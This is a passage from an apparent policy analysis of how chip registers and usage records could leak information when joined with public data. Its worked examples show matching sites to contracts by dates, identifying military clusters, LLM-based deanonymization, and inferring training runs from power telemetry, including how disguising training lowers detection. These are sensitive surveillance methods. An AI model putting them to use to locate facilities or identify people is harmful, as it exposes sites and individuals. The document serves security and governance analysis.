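Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel show in the same collection how a seemingly harmless change breaks this design. Suppose someone adds each employee's start date to the salary table. A user looks up Ana's start date, which isn't secret, and then asks for the salary of the person who started that day. Both questions are permitted, but together they reveal Ana's pay. They call the start date an "almost key" because it links names to salaries nearly as well as the secret table does. If three people started that day, the user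 gets three possible salaries, so the risk is greater when fewer records share a date. Moving the start date to the table of names would fix the problem.

Lunt noticed that two tables can together leak information even if they share no field. If a table of names and a table of salaries list employees in the same order, the tenth salary belongs to the tenth name. Shuffling one of the tables prevents this, and a court suggested a similar fix for Halperin's list of memorandum titles.

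The closest example for compute comes from *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide to secure databases by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues from the US National Computer Security Center. The names of companies and government agencies are public, but which company works for which agency may be classified. Ashby and colleagues think designers can protect such associations well by storing and labelling them separately. They are less hopeful about rules that make a collection secret once it reaches a certain size. Some researchers, including Catherine Meadows, considered such rules fundamentally unsound.

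Separate storage only controls joins inside the database, though. Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users know only what the database contains, an assumption Ashby and colleagues consider unrealistic. Tracking what each user has already seen could help, but Jajodia warns that it is cumbersome and catches only a few kinds of inference.

The problem remains unsolved for cloud databases. *Secure data outsourcing in presence of the inference problem* (Jebali, Sassi and Jemai, 2020) reviews schemes that split a table between several cloud companies so that no company holds both halves of a sensitive pair. Many of these schemes assume that the companies' servers don't communicate. A government could divide its chip records between agencies in the same way, but a spy who broke into two agencies could still join the halves.

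### How few facts single something out

A start date can nearly identify someone because few people share it, and combinations of facts work even better. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured this in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using fifteen months of phone location records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each a rough place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Blurring the data protected people surprisingly little, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser still singled out about 79 percent as many people.

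In 2021, de Montjoye and two co-authors estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of people even in a dataset of 60 million, although they could prove a lower bound of only 22 percent. Critics had suggested that people would be harder to pick out of a larger dataset. Another 2021 study, cited in American Affairs' *Data-Broke*, picked out 91.2 percent of 3.5 million people from as few as four of the phone apps they used.

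Even if a trail of four points fits only one phone, it doesn't include the owner's name. To identify the owner, an investigator needs a second table that has both the name and some of the same points, such as a set of dated social media posts.

### A defence project in a commercial data centre

Suppose a government keeps a register of chip locations:

| Site | Chips | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Quarry Road | 6,000 | March 3 |
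| 2 Harbour Way | 9,000 | June 17 |
| 80 Mill Lane | 4,000 | September 9 |

A property database lists the tenants:

| Site | Tenant |
|---|---|
| 14 Quarry Road | Brightmere |
| 2 Harbour Way | Tolland |
| 80 Mill Lane | Pennick |

A public procurement website lists government contracts:

| Company | Customer | Work | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightmere | Health ministry | Reading medical scans | March 10 |
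| Tolland | Air force | Recognising aircraft in satellite images | June 24 |
| Pennick | Tax office | Detecting fraud | September 14 |

Even without the chip register, joining the tenant list to the contracts by company name shows that 2 Harbour Way, an ordinary commercial building, probably hosts an air force project. Joining the chip register by address then shows that the project may have up to 9,000 chips, which gives a rival an idea of its importance.

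The government might respond by persuading whoever runs the property database to delete the tenants' names. The chip register and the contracts would then have no site or company in common, but both would still include dates. The air force contract began a week after the Harbour Way chips were installed. The Quarry Road chips had already been in place for almost four months, and the Mill Lane chips arrived later. The installation date is therefore an almost key, like Ana's start date.

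With only three sites, matching by date is easy. If *n* sites installed chips at random times during a year, and a contract normally starts within *w* days of its installation, then

expected wrong candidates = (*n* − 1) × *w* ÷ 365.

For a two-week window, this gives 0.4 wrong candidates among 12 sites but 7.6 among 200. Matching a second field narrows the search. If the contract calls for roughly 9,000 chips and only one site in ten is about that size, the 7.6 wrong candidates fall to about 0.8. Publishing only the quarter in which each site installed its chips would raise that 0.8 to about 5. Deleting names protects little unless the keeper of the register also makes dates and sizes less precise.

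### Chips in Chinese military procurement notices

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (June 2022) applied similar methods to purchase notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. It analysed 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 public contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Few people would have noticed any of these contracts individually.

Some notices state the purpose, so they don't need to be joined to other records. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models. Other notices give a chip's specifications but not its name. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*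 reports that investigators sometimes identified Nvidia chips from the specifications alone.

Memory size can be the shared field. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 Jamestown Foundation study of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, a figure that matched Nvidia's H200 but no Chinese chip in production. A reader who joins the tender to a list of chip specifications can infer that the university wanted the H200. This works only while one product has that figure, and a buyer who knows about the method can ask for "at least 100 gigabytes" instead.

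Company names link contract notices to the suppliers behind them. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 and identified 1,560 winning organisations. Public information on the 338 that had won at least two contracts allowed the suppliers to be sorted into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and newer commercial vendors. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traces 374 companies through more than 3,800 records. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA buyers asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800.

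These records are much better evidence of what units wanted than of what they have. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* notes that the 2022 study couldn't confirm deliveries, and that the PLA also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in the period the study covered. McFaul and Bresnick say the notices they studied can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

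#### Did the research make Beijing close its databases?

In 2023, foreign researchers lost access to several Chinese databases. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* confirms that the centre received notice in March of changes to its access to CNKI, China's main academic database. BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* quotes a similar notice from the University of California, Berkeley. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), the company database Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number in April, which made many US government reports hard to verify.

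The reason is less certain. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, quote a Wall Street Journal report that American think tank studies, including *Silicon Twist*, had alarmed senior officials. The report also said that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told data companies in March to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents and other records. The newspaper cited anonymous people who had consulted with Chinese authorities.

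Zhu and Xie (2023), in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*, report another explanation. Wind, a financial data company, began blocking foreign users from some data in September 2022, including companies' shareholders and ultimate owners. Its salespeople blamed new data-export rules that took effect that month. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. The restrictions were uneven, since more than ten foreign customers told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use everything except the company registry.

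The two explanations could both be true, because officials worried about think tanks could have used the export rules to restrict them. Wind's first restrictions came three months after *Silicon Twist* and in the same month the rules took effect, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation. No public official document confirms that the think tank studies were the cause.

If Beijing did want to stop this kind of research, company ownership data was a sensible target. A procurement notice names the supplier, and the registry links that name to owners and related companies. But the restrictions don't seem to have stopped the work, since CSET and Costello's firm WireScreen both analysed military notices issued after March 2023.

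### Map labels and photographs of US bases

Pictures can also link records. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) reports a Bellingcat investigation of four large American bases in Kuwait, Jordan and Qatar, none of which is secret. Google Maps labelled buildings inside the bases, including headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points.

Members of the public can add labels, so a label could be wrong. Bellingcat therefore checked the one for the main headquarters at Camp Buehring in Kuwait. The US military had published a photograph of soldiers in front of a headquarters there, and Bellingcat matched the flagpoles and layout in it to the satellite image at the labelled spot. This match linked the photograph to the label and confirmed the building's purpose. Google's reviews also indicated when one of the camp's gyms was busiest.

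Iranian strikes destroyed both buildings. That doesn't show that Iran used the map. The experts Vandermeersch interviewed said only that such information could have helped, and Iran had other sources, reportedly including Russian satellite images. A better test would compare how often Iran hit labelled buildings with how often it hit similar unlabelled ones.

The map study is still a useful warning for data centres. A commercial campus may have a dozen similar halls, but a photograph in a contractor's brochure could show which hall has the extra cooling equipment.

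### Stolen and purchased personnel data

In 2015, Chinese state-backed hackers stole records on over twenty million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. The files covered federal employees, applicants and people with security clearances, as well as spouses and others who lived with them. American Affairs argues that adversaries have since combined such records with data from other breaches and from the open market to build a detailed picture of US national security staff.

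Data brokers openly sell personal records. *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (Sherman, 2025) describes a study in which researchers set up two websites, one apparently in Singapore, and asked American data brokers for records on military personnel. They bought names with contact, health and financial details for thousands of serving troops, for as little as 12 cents per person. Some brokers limited the data to people near bases known to house special forces.

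Evidence that a foreign service has joined these sources is harder to find. In 2020, Zach Dorfman reported in *Foreign Policy* that former US officials said China had used stolen data to identify CIA officers in Africa and Europe. Intelligence officials rarely publish proof of such claims.

The *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing after the OPM theft because the stolen data could expose them. The files included background checks on State Department employees. If Chinese analysts compared them with a list of embassy staff, anyone on the list but missing from the files might be a CIA officer.

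A chip register could expose defence sites in the same way. Suppose a government leaves its military clusters out of the register to protect them. A spy who steals the register and compares it with a list of buildings that have large power connections and industrial cooling can see which buildings the register omits. Some will be ordinary factories or data centres without AI chips, but the military clusters will be among them. Leaving military clusters out is safest when the register also omits many ordinary sites.

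### How language models make linking cheaper

A simple join requires the shared fields to match exactly, but real records are messy. One file might have "Tolland Ltd, Unit 2, Harbour Way", another "Tolland Systems", and a third only a description of a company that analyses satellite images by the port. People can see that these are probably the same company, but matching records by hand takes time.

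Language models can do much of this comparison. Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer tested them in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025) by asking whether two descriptions referred to the same thing. With few or no examples, the best models performed about as well as older models trained on thousands of correctly matched pairs. This matters because a spy who steals an unfamiliar register won't have thousands of them.

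In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can link profiles of the same person. Their system used a language model to extract identifying details from a person's posts, searched another collection for similar profiles, and had a model check the best candidates. They tested it on known pairs, such as Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles belonging to the same people. In the best case, it found the right match for 68 percent of people, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost no matches at that accuracy.

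For every 100 Hacker News users in the test, the method correctly matched 68 to their other profile, wrongly matched about 8, and found no match for the rest. But these users had mentioned their other profile publicly, so people who try to stay anonymous may be harder to find.

In another 2026 experiment, Tianshi Li used language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists, all from a public dataset, to specific published works. Some of these links uniquely identified the scientist.

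The results for people are relevant to data centres, but accuracy could be higher or lower. It could be higher because planning files and tenders contain precise sizes and dates that people's posts usually lack, or lower because a company can hide behind a subsidiary more easily than a person can change how they write. Commercial claims can't replace a test. The Chinese company MizarVision, which analyses satellite images and aircraft and ship signals, says it tracked the US build-up before the operation to capture Venezuela's president "months in advance". The company doesn't disclose the sources of its data (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

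### Where linking fails

Even an accurate matcher makes many mistakes when it has enough records to compare. Suppose a rival compares 2,000 sites with 5,000 contracts, which makes 10 million possible pairs, and only 100 of them are real. A system that finds 90 of the real pairs and wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 false pairs also produces about 100 false matches, so more than half of the rival's list is wrong. An analyst can still use the list to decide which sites to photograph, but a saboteur who acts on it directly would hit the wrong building more often than not.

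Shell companies hide the link between a site and its real user. If Tolland leases Harbour Way through a new company with no other business, the lease and the air force contract no longer share a name. Intermediaries have the same effect on purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes restricted Nvidia chips hidden inside large orders for many products, often handled by regional resellers. CSET noted in 2022 that the PLA also buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, so a record of who bought the chips may not mention the military.

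Carelessly reused contact details can restore a broken link between records. According to Fifotech's *AMD NVIDIA Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, CSET suspected that the supplier Beijing Hengsheng Technology was a front company partly because "dozens" of other Beijing consultancies used the same email addresses. Shared contact details can also mislead, because an agent who registers companies may give hundreds of unrelated clients the same address. In the invented warehouse case, the office that the holding company shares with an AI developer is good evidence of a link if only those two use it, but very weak evidence if 300 companies do.

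Shared buildings cause a similar error. Many data centres rent space to several customers, and joining records by address attributes all the chips in the building to each customer. If Harbour Way has eight tenants, the air force project might have 200 of the 9,000 chips or nearly all of them. A register that lists the owner or end-user of each chip, rather than only the building, would show how many.

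## Timing: how usage records over time reveal what a cluster is doing

A rival could probably work out what 100,000 AI chips in one building were doing from an hourly record of their load over three months. A load that rises every morning and falls every night suggests that the cluster serves users, while one that stays flat for weeks and then stops suggests training. A single reading that showed the chips at nearly full load at noon on April 14 wouldn't be enough, because they might have been training a model, answering users at the busiest hour of the day or running a brief test.

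A series of readings also shows when the work began and ended, and whether the cluster has grown. A reader can then match those dates to outside events, much as an analyst could have compared the dated memorandum titles in the Halperin case with a calendar of crises.

### How much computation went into a model

With a chip count and two dates, a rival can estimate the size of a training run:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds.

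Chips achieve only part of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100, running at 40 percent of the peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

Usage records show how many chips ran and for how long, and public specifications give each chip's peak speed. The fraction of that peak the run achieved is harder to find. If it could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, the run used between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The load figure in a usage record doesn't narrow this range much, because monitoring tools usually report how much of the time a chip is busy, and a chip can be busy all day at 40 percent of its peak. Power readings can at least limit how much computation was possible, and *Can Power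 Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record.

The invented run would be large by current standards. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which makes the invented run almost five times the size of GPT-5's. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The invented run is also large enough to trigger extra duties for developers under EU law (above 10^25) and California law (above 10^26).

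A rival can turn the figure into a rough model size. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so

parameters ≈ √(training compute ÷ 120).

For 3.1 × 10^26 operations, this gives about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The rule is crude. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, it gives about 560 billion parameters, but the model has 405 billion. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

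A large run also does not guarantee a leading model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute.

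Outsiders overestimate partly because they have to guess. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Claude Mythos took around 10^27 operations. His estimate could still be right, since McCandlish was speaking of most models, and a commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks Mythos may be an exception. Usage records would let a rival replace such guesses with a calculation. Developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing them has a downside.

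A rival could learn more from the figure by combining it with public data. On the same day, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Usage records would show how much computation each model took to train. A rival with both could work out how efficiently Anthropic trains and how quickly its methods are improving.

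### How training, serving and idling differ

In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips exchange results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second. Processing takes 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

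All the chips' power use rises and falls together, so the swings add up. If each chip draws 850 watts at its peak, a 30 percent drop is about 250 watts, and with 100,000 chips the building's demand would swing by roughly 25 megawatts every second or so. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) describes the same alternation between two power levels in a data centre's total demand. Grid operators have noticed these swings too. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official at the Texas reliability organisation compared the load of AI data centres to that of steel mills.

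When a cluster serves users, its power draw varies from second to second without a fixed cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds new ones and drops finished ones at every step. Over a day, the load follows the users' waking hours, although a service with customers on every continent may have only a shallow dip at night. Idle chips draw a small, nearly constant amount of power.

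How close a cluster comes to its maximum power is another clue to whether it is training or serving models. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked about 3 percent below the maximum rating and serving about 21 percent below.

Failures also look different in training and serving. If one chip fails in a training run, the other chips usually have to stop, load the last saved copy of the model and resume. The record shows thousands of chips dropping almost to idle and returning together some minutes later. When a serving machine fails, the software sends its requests elsewhere and the rest of the cluster carries on. A sudden stop with no restart is more ambiguous, since the developer may have finished the run, abandoned it or lost power.

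The rhythm can also link separate sites. A developer can train one model across several campuses, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how this produces matching swings at several electricity substations. Grid operators currently see these as separate events. Someone who compiled the readings could match them by rhythm and infer that the campuses were working on the same job.

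Grid rules may make these patterns harder to see. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the utility Southern Company now limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts when they repeat at rates between once every ten seconds and five times a second. An operator that installs batteries to meet this limit also smooths out much of the power pattern that indicates training.

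### How accurately software can tell them apart

Researchers who want to verify compliance with rules on AI training have tested whether software can recognise these patterns. Their methods are meant for inspectors, but a spy who stole an inspector's recordings could run the same analysis.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry that Nvidia's chips already provide, sampled once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single chip ten million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured current, but fitted software only to recordings of permitted work, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated power-meter readings for a whole data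 centre.

| Study | Data | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work | Often below 50% when fitted to one consumer GPU and used on data centre chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other jobs | 97% accuracy in separating training, serving and other work | A single H200 chip |
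| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of the training periods | One chip and a small model; fails if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre power | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with 1% false alarms | No measurements from a real facility |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their software on AI models that were new to it, so it seems to recognise training in general. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters, which never happens in serving. Kimpson's monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But when Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised the alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

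As with matching sites to contracts, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged cases when real cases are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs. If 50 of 1,000 jobs on a cloud service were training, it would flag about 49 of them along with 29 others, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training. An analyst who watches one cluster for weeks can do better by comparing many readings, unless the cluster regularly runs another kind of job with a similar pattern.

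Accuracy also falls when operators disguise their training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, it fell to between 43 and 87 percent. However, disguising training generally makes it slower or less efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that it would probably be difficult to use measurements such as power to distinguish between workloads if a state was trying to cheat.

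A spy often has an easier task than an inspector, because the inspector has to catch an operator who is hiding something. A company that trains models legally has little reason to disguise its work from its own monitoring system, so a method too weak to enforce a treaty could still reveal a great deal about that company if its records leaked.

### What each time resolution reveals

The interval between readings determines what a thief can learn from them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud companies already keep fairly detailed billing records, including chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), chip types, power draw and network use.

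Suppose the invented run of 100,000 chips lasted from March 10 to June 7. It would have used 216 million chip-hours, the same as about 24,700 chips running all year. The training formula gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations in both cases, so the yearly total limits how much training the customer could have done that year. But it doesn't show which of the two happened, or whether the customer ran one large job, ten small ones or a service for users.

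Monthly bills would show 52.8 million chip-hours in March, 72 million in April, 74.4 million in May and 16.8 million in June. April and May both average 2.4 million a day, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips running nonstop. At that rate, March had 22 days of work and June had 7, so a reader can work out the exact start and end dates from the four totals. The dates would be much less certain if the customer also ran other jobs or added the chips gradually.

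Hourly load readings show the daily cycle of a user-facing service and most restarts. Detecting the once-a-second training cycle in a building's total power requires more frequent readings. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, detection worked with two readings a second but fell to 33 percent with one. A meter that takes one reading a second catches a one-second cycle at nearly the same point each time, so the swings almost disappear. Rahman and Tajdari could use one reading a second because they had nine measurements from each chip and didn't depend on seeing the cycle.

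| Record | How much | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | Chip-hours, and so a limit on training compute | No | The year at best |
| Monthly bills | The number of chips too, if the load is steady | A hint, if usage jumps for a few months | The month, or the exact day for a single steady job |
| Hourly load | Chips in use at any hour | Usually separates serving from a long training run | The hour |
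| Second-by-second telemetry | As with hourly load, with a better estimate of the work done | Training, serving or idle, with the errors found in the studies | The second |

The recording interval has almost no effect on whether a record reveals where a cluster is and whose it is. A record reveals both only if it includes a site and an account name, or if someone can link it to a record that does. Someone could therefore learn both from a yearly total with a company's name and address on it, but neither from second-by-second telemetry without such details.

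### Forecasting releases and changes of plan

Developers finish most of the computation for a model well before they release it. When Epoch AI compares AI companies' spending with their models, it matches spending in one period to models released a quarter later. If the hypothetical run ended on June 7, a rival might expect a release around September.

The rival could make this forecast even before the run ended. If the developer's last three large runs each took about 90 days, a new one that starts on March 10 will probably finish in early June. Older usage records also show when past runs ended, and the rival can compare those dates with the models' public release dates to learn how long the developer usually waits before releasing a model.

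Such a forecast could easily be wrong by months. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and they test the model for safety. If it does badly in these tests, they may postpone its release or never release it. The run might also have been an experiment, with no plan to sell the resulting model.

Usage records can also reveal a change of plan. Say a cloud company has 100,000 chips, of which customers use 70,000 and its own staff 30,000. Over two weeks, the customers' share falls to 40,000 and the staff's rises to 60,000. The company probably planned this shift, because the chips would probably have sat idle for a while if the customers had simply left. If the extra 30,000 chips then run at a constant load, the company has probably started a large training run. A daily cycle would suggest it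 is serving a product of its own.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats this division as informative, including compute allocation as one of its three measures. The company expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. Under such an agreement, if a developer moved chips from serving back to training, that could be an early sign that it was preparing to leave.

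Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) already gives the public rough estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly to serve users). A usage record would add when a developer shifted compute between these uses and at which cluster.

### Where usage records mislead

#### Many jobs in one cluster

Most chips aren't part of a single giant training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half.

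When a cluster runs many small jobs, their power cycles are out of step and largely cancel out. If *J* equal jobs share the cluster, total power typically swings by 1/√*J* as much as it would for a single job using every chip. For example, if one job on 100,000 chips causes a swing of 25 megawatts, 1,000 jobs of 100 chips each would typically cause a swing of about 0.8 megawatts. A meter for the whole building would then reveal little about any one job. Records for each customer's account avoid this problem because they measure each customer's usage separately.

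One large job is much harder to hide among other jobs. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the software still detected training that made up only a fifth of the computing load.

#### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also split one training run across data centres. If the invented run used ten sites with 10,000 chips each, a rival with one site's records would calculate about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the true figure. Ansari notes that classification becomes less accurate when developers distribute training across cloud providers, and Rahman finds that large runs are feasible even across many small sites, though at a much higher cost.

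A rival who compiles the records of all ten sites can recover the run's total size. If the records list the same customer, the rival only has to add them up. If they don't, ten jobs that start and stop on the same days still strongly suggest a single run, even if the sites exchange results too rarely for their usage to rise and fall together second by second. The total may overstate the run's effective size, because copies of a model trained at separate sites diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

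#### Reinforcement learning and other lookalikes

In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving users, and only some of it learning from the scores those answers receive. If separate chips handle the two tasks, the ones producing answers may look like they are running an ordinary service. The lack of a daily cycle in their usage would be a clue that they aren't serving users, but software that classifies five seconds of data at a time can't detect it. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings covered three forms of training but not reinforcement learning, so their 97 percent figure may not apply here.

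Conversely, Kimpson and colleagues warn that a cluster processing a large batch of documents overnight may have a regular cycle that resembles training. A developer might run such a batch to test a finished model or to generate artificial training data for the next one, and a power reading wouldn't show which purpose it served.

### How quickly a snapshot loses value

The world's computing capacity is growing so fast that any record of it soon becomes incomplete. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the chips in a snapshot all stay in use, the share of current capacity that it covers after *t* months is

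share covered = 2^(−*t* ÷ 7).

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that compute grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The table shows how quickly a complete list of the world's AI chips would go out of date at each growth rate.

| Age of the list | Share covered at 3.3 times a year | Share covered at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 62% |
| 1 year | 30% | 38% |
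| 2 years | 9% | 15% |

The slower rate is probably the better guide to the near future. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If this continues, growth in the total will settle near the same rate, and a list would then lose half its coverage in about nine months.

The ranking of sites changes quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, seven months after a list was stolen, the largest data centre on it would have only half the capacity of the new record holder, which might not be on the list.

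Facts in the same record lose their value at different rates. A forecast of a model's release is worthless once the model is out, and a cluster's training activity in March is weak evidence of what it is doing in December. Addresses stay useful much longer, because data centres don't move and their owners often replace old chips with new ones in the same building. A two-year-old register might cover only a tenth of the world's capacity, but most of its addresses could still be correct.

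## What public sources already reveal, and what a register would add

A thief who steals a chip register gains little from an address that is already on a public map, even if that address stays correct for years. The harm from the theft depends on the records' added value, which is what an adversary can learn from them but not from other sources.

Suppose a rival estimates from satellite images that a site has between 150,000 and 300,000 AI chips. A register entry giving the exact count, 210,000, would remove that uncertainty. The address in the same entry would add nothing, because the rival already needed it to find the site in the images. How much an entry adds also depends on who reads it, since an intelligence service with its own satellites already knows more than a criminal who can only search the web.

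Quist's argument that adversaries can compile public records themselves applies when a compilation adds almost no value. Chip records are harder to judge because outsiders can look up some fields, estimate others and only guess at the rest.

### RAND's three tests

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies restricted access to some of their maps and location data, often in a hurry and without much guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with maps and satellite images, asked RAND, a policy research organisation, whether such data would really help an attacker. RAND's 2004 study recommended that officials apply three tests in order:

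- Usefulness: would the information help an attacker choose a target, find it or plan the attack?
- Uniqueness: would the attacker struggle to get the same information elsewhere, for example by visiting the site?
- Costs and benefits: would restricting the information improve security by enough to justify the loss to everyone else who uses it?

Usefulness and uniqueness together measure added value. The cost-benefit test then settles whether officials should do anything about it.

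RAND's researchers searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published location data. From these they chose 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive details of important sites.

| RAND's rating | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful after closer study | 36 | 5.7% |
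| Useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

RAND's data specialists made the first-glance estimate by themselves. The number fell from 493 to 36 after they went through the datasets with colleagues who had studied how attackers plan. For example, the team rated the usefulness of the Toxics Release Inventory as low and found many other sources for the same facts, although a list of the chemicals that industrial sites release sounds like something a terrorist would want. The team also came across some unexpected alternative sources, such as a scuba diver's website that described the currents around an oil platform off Santa Barbara.

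The percentages are calculated correctly but easy to misread. RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), applies the figure of under 1 percent to federal websites and databases in general. RAND had picked the 629 datasets for their apparent sensitivity, so the share among all federal data is probably lower. The count of four is also uncertain because agencies had already withdrawn those datasets or put them behind passwords, and RAND's researchers couldn't open two of them.

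A bigger weakness, for anyone worried about the mosaic effect, is that RAND left out new information that someone might create by combining sources. RAND says its results don't rule out that danger. Testing datasets one at a time can easily miss it. In the salary example, Ana's start date would have looked useless on its own. RAND found that about 40 percent of the 70 datasets with at least slight significance were tools for analysing and comparing sites, many of which combined data from several sources. RAND thought outsiders could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis, which is even easier now that language models can link records with little effort.

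RAND's percentages also don't carry over to chip records. Terrorists who lack information about one target can attack another, which is probably a large part of why RAND rated no dataset as essential. But a rival who wants to know how much compute a particular developer has can't switch to a different developer. The tests still apply, but "useful" now means that a record helps answer one of the five questions of strategic intelligence.

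### How Epoch AI finds and measures a data centre

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres shows how many of those questions outsiders can answer without a register. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers compile news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images, and link them by location.

The researchers usually start with a lead from the news, a company announcement or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Warehouses and factories can look like data centres from above, so the researchers check for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

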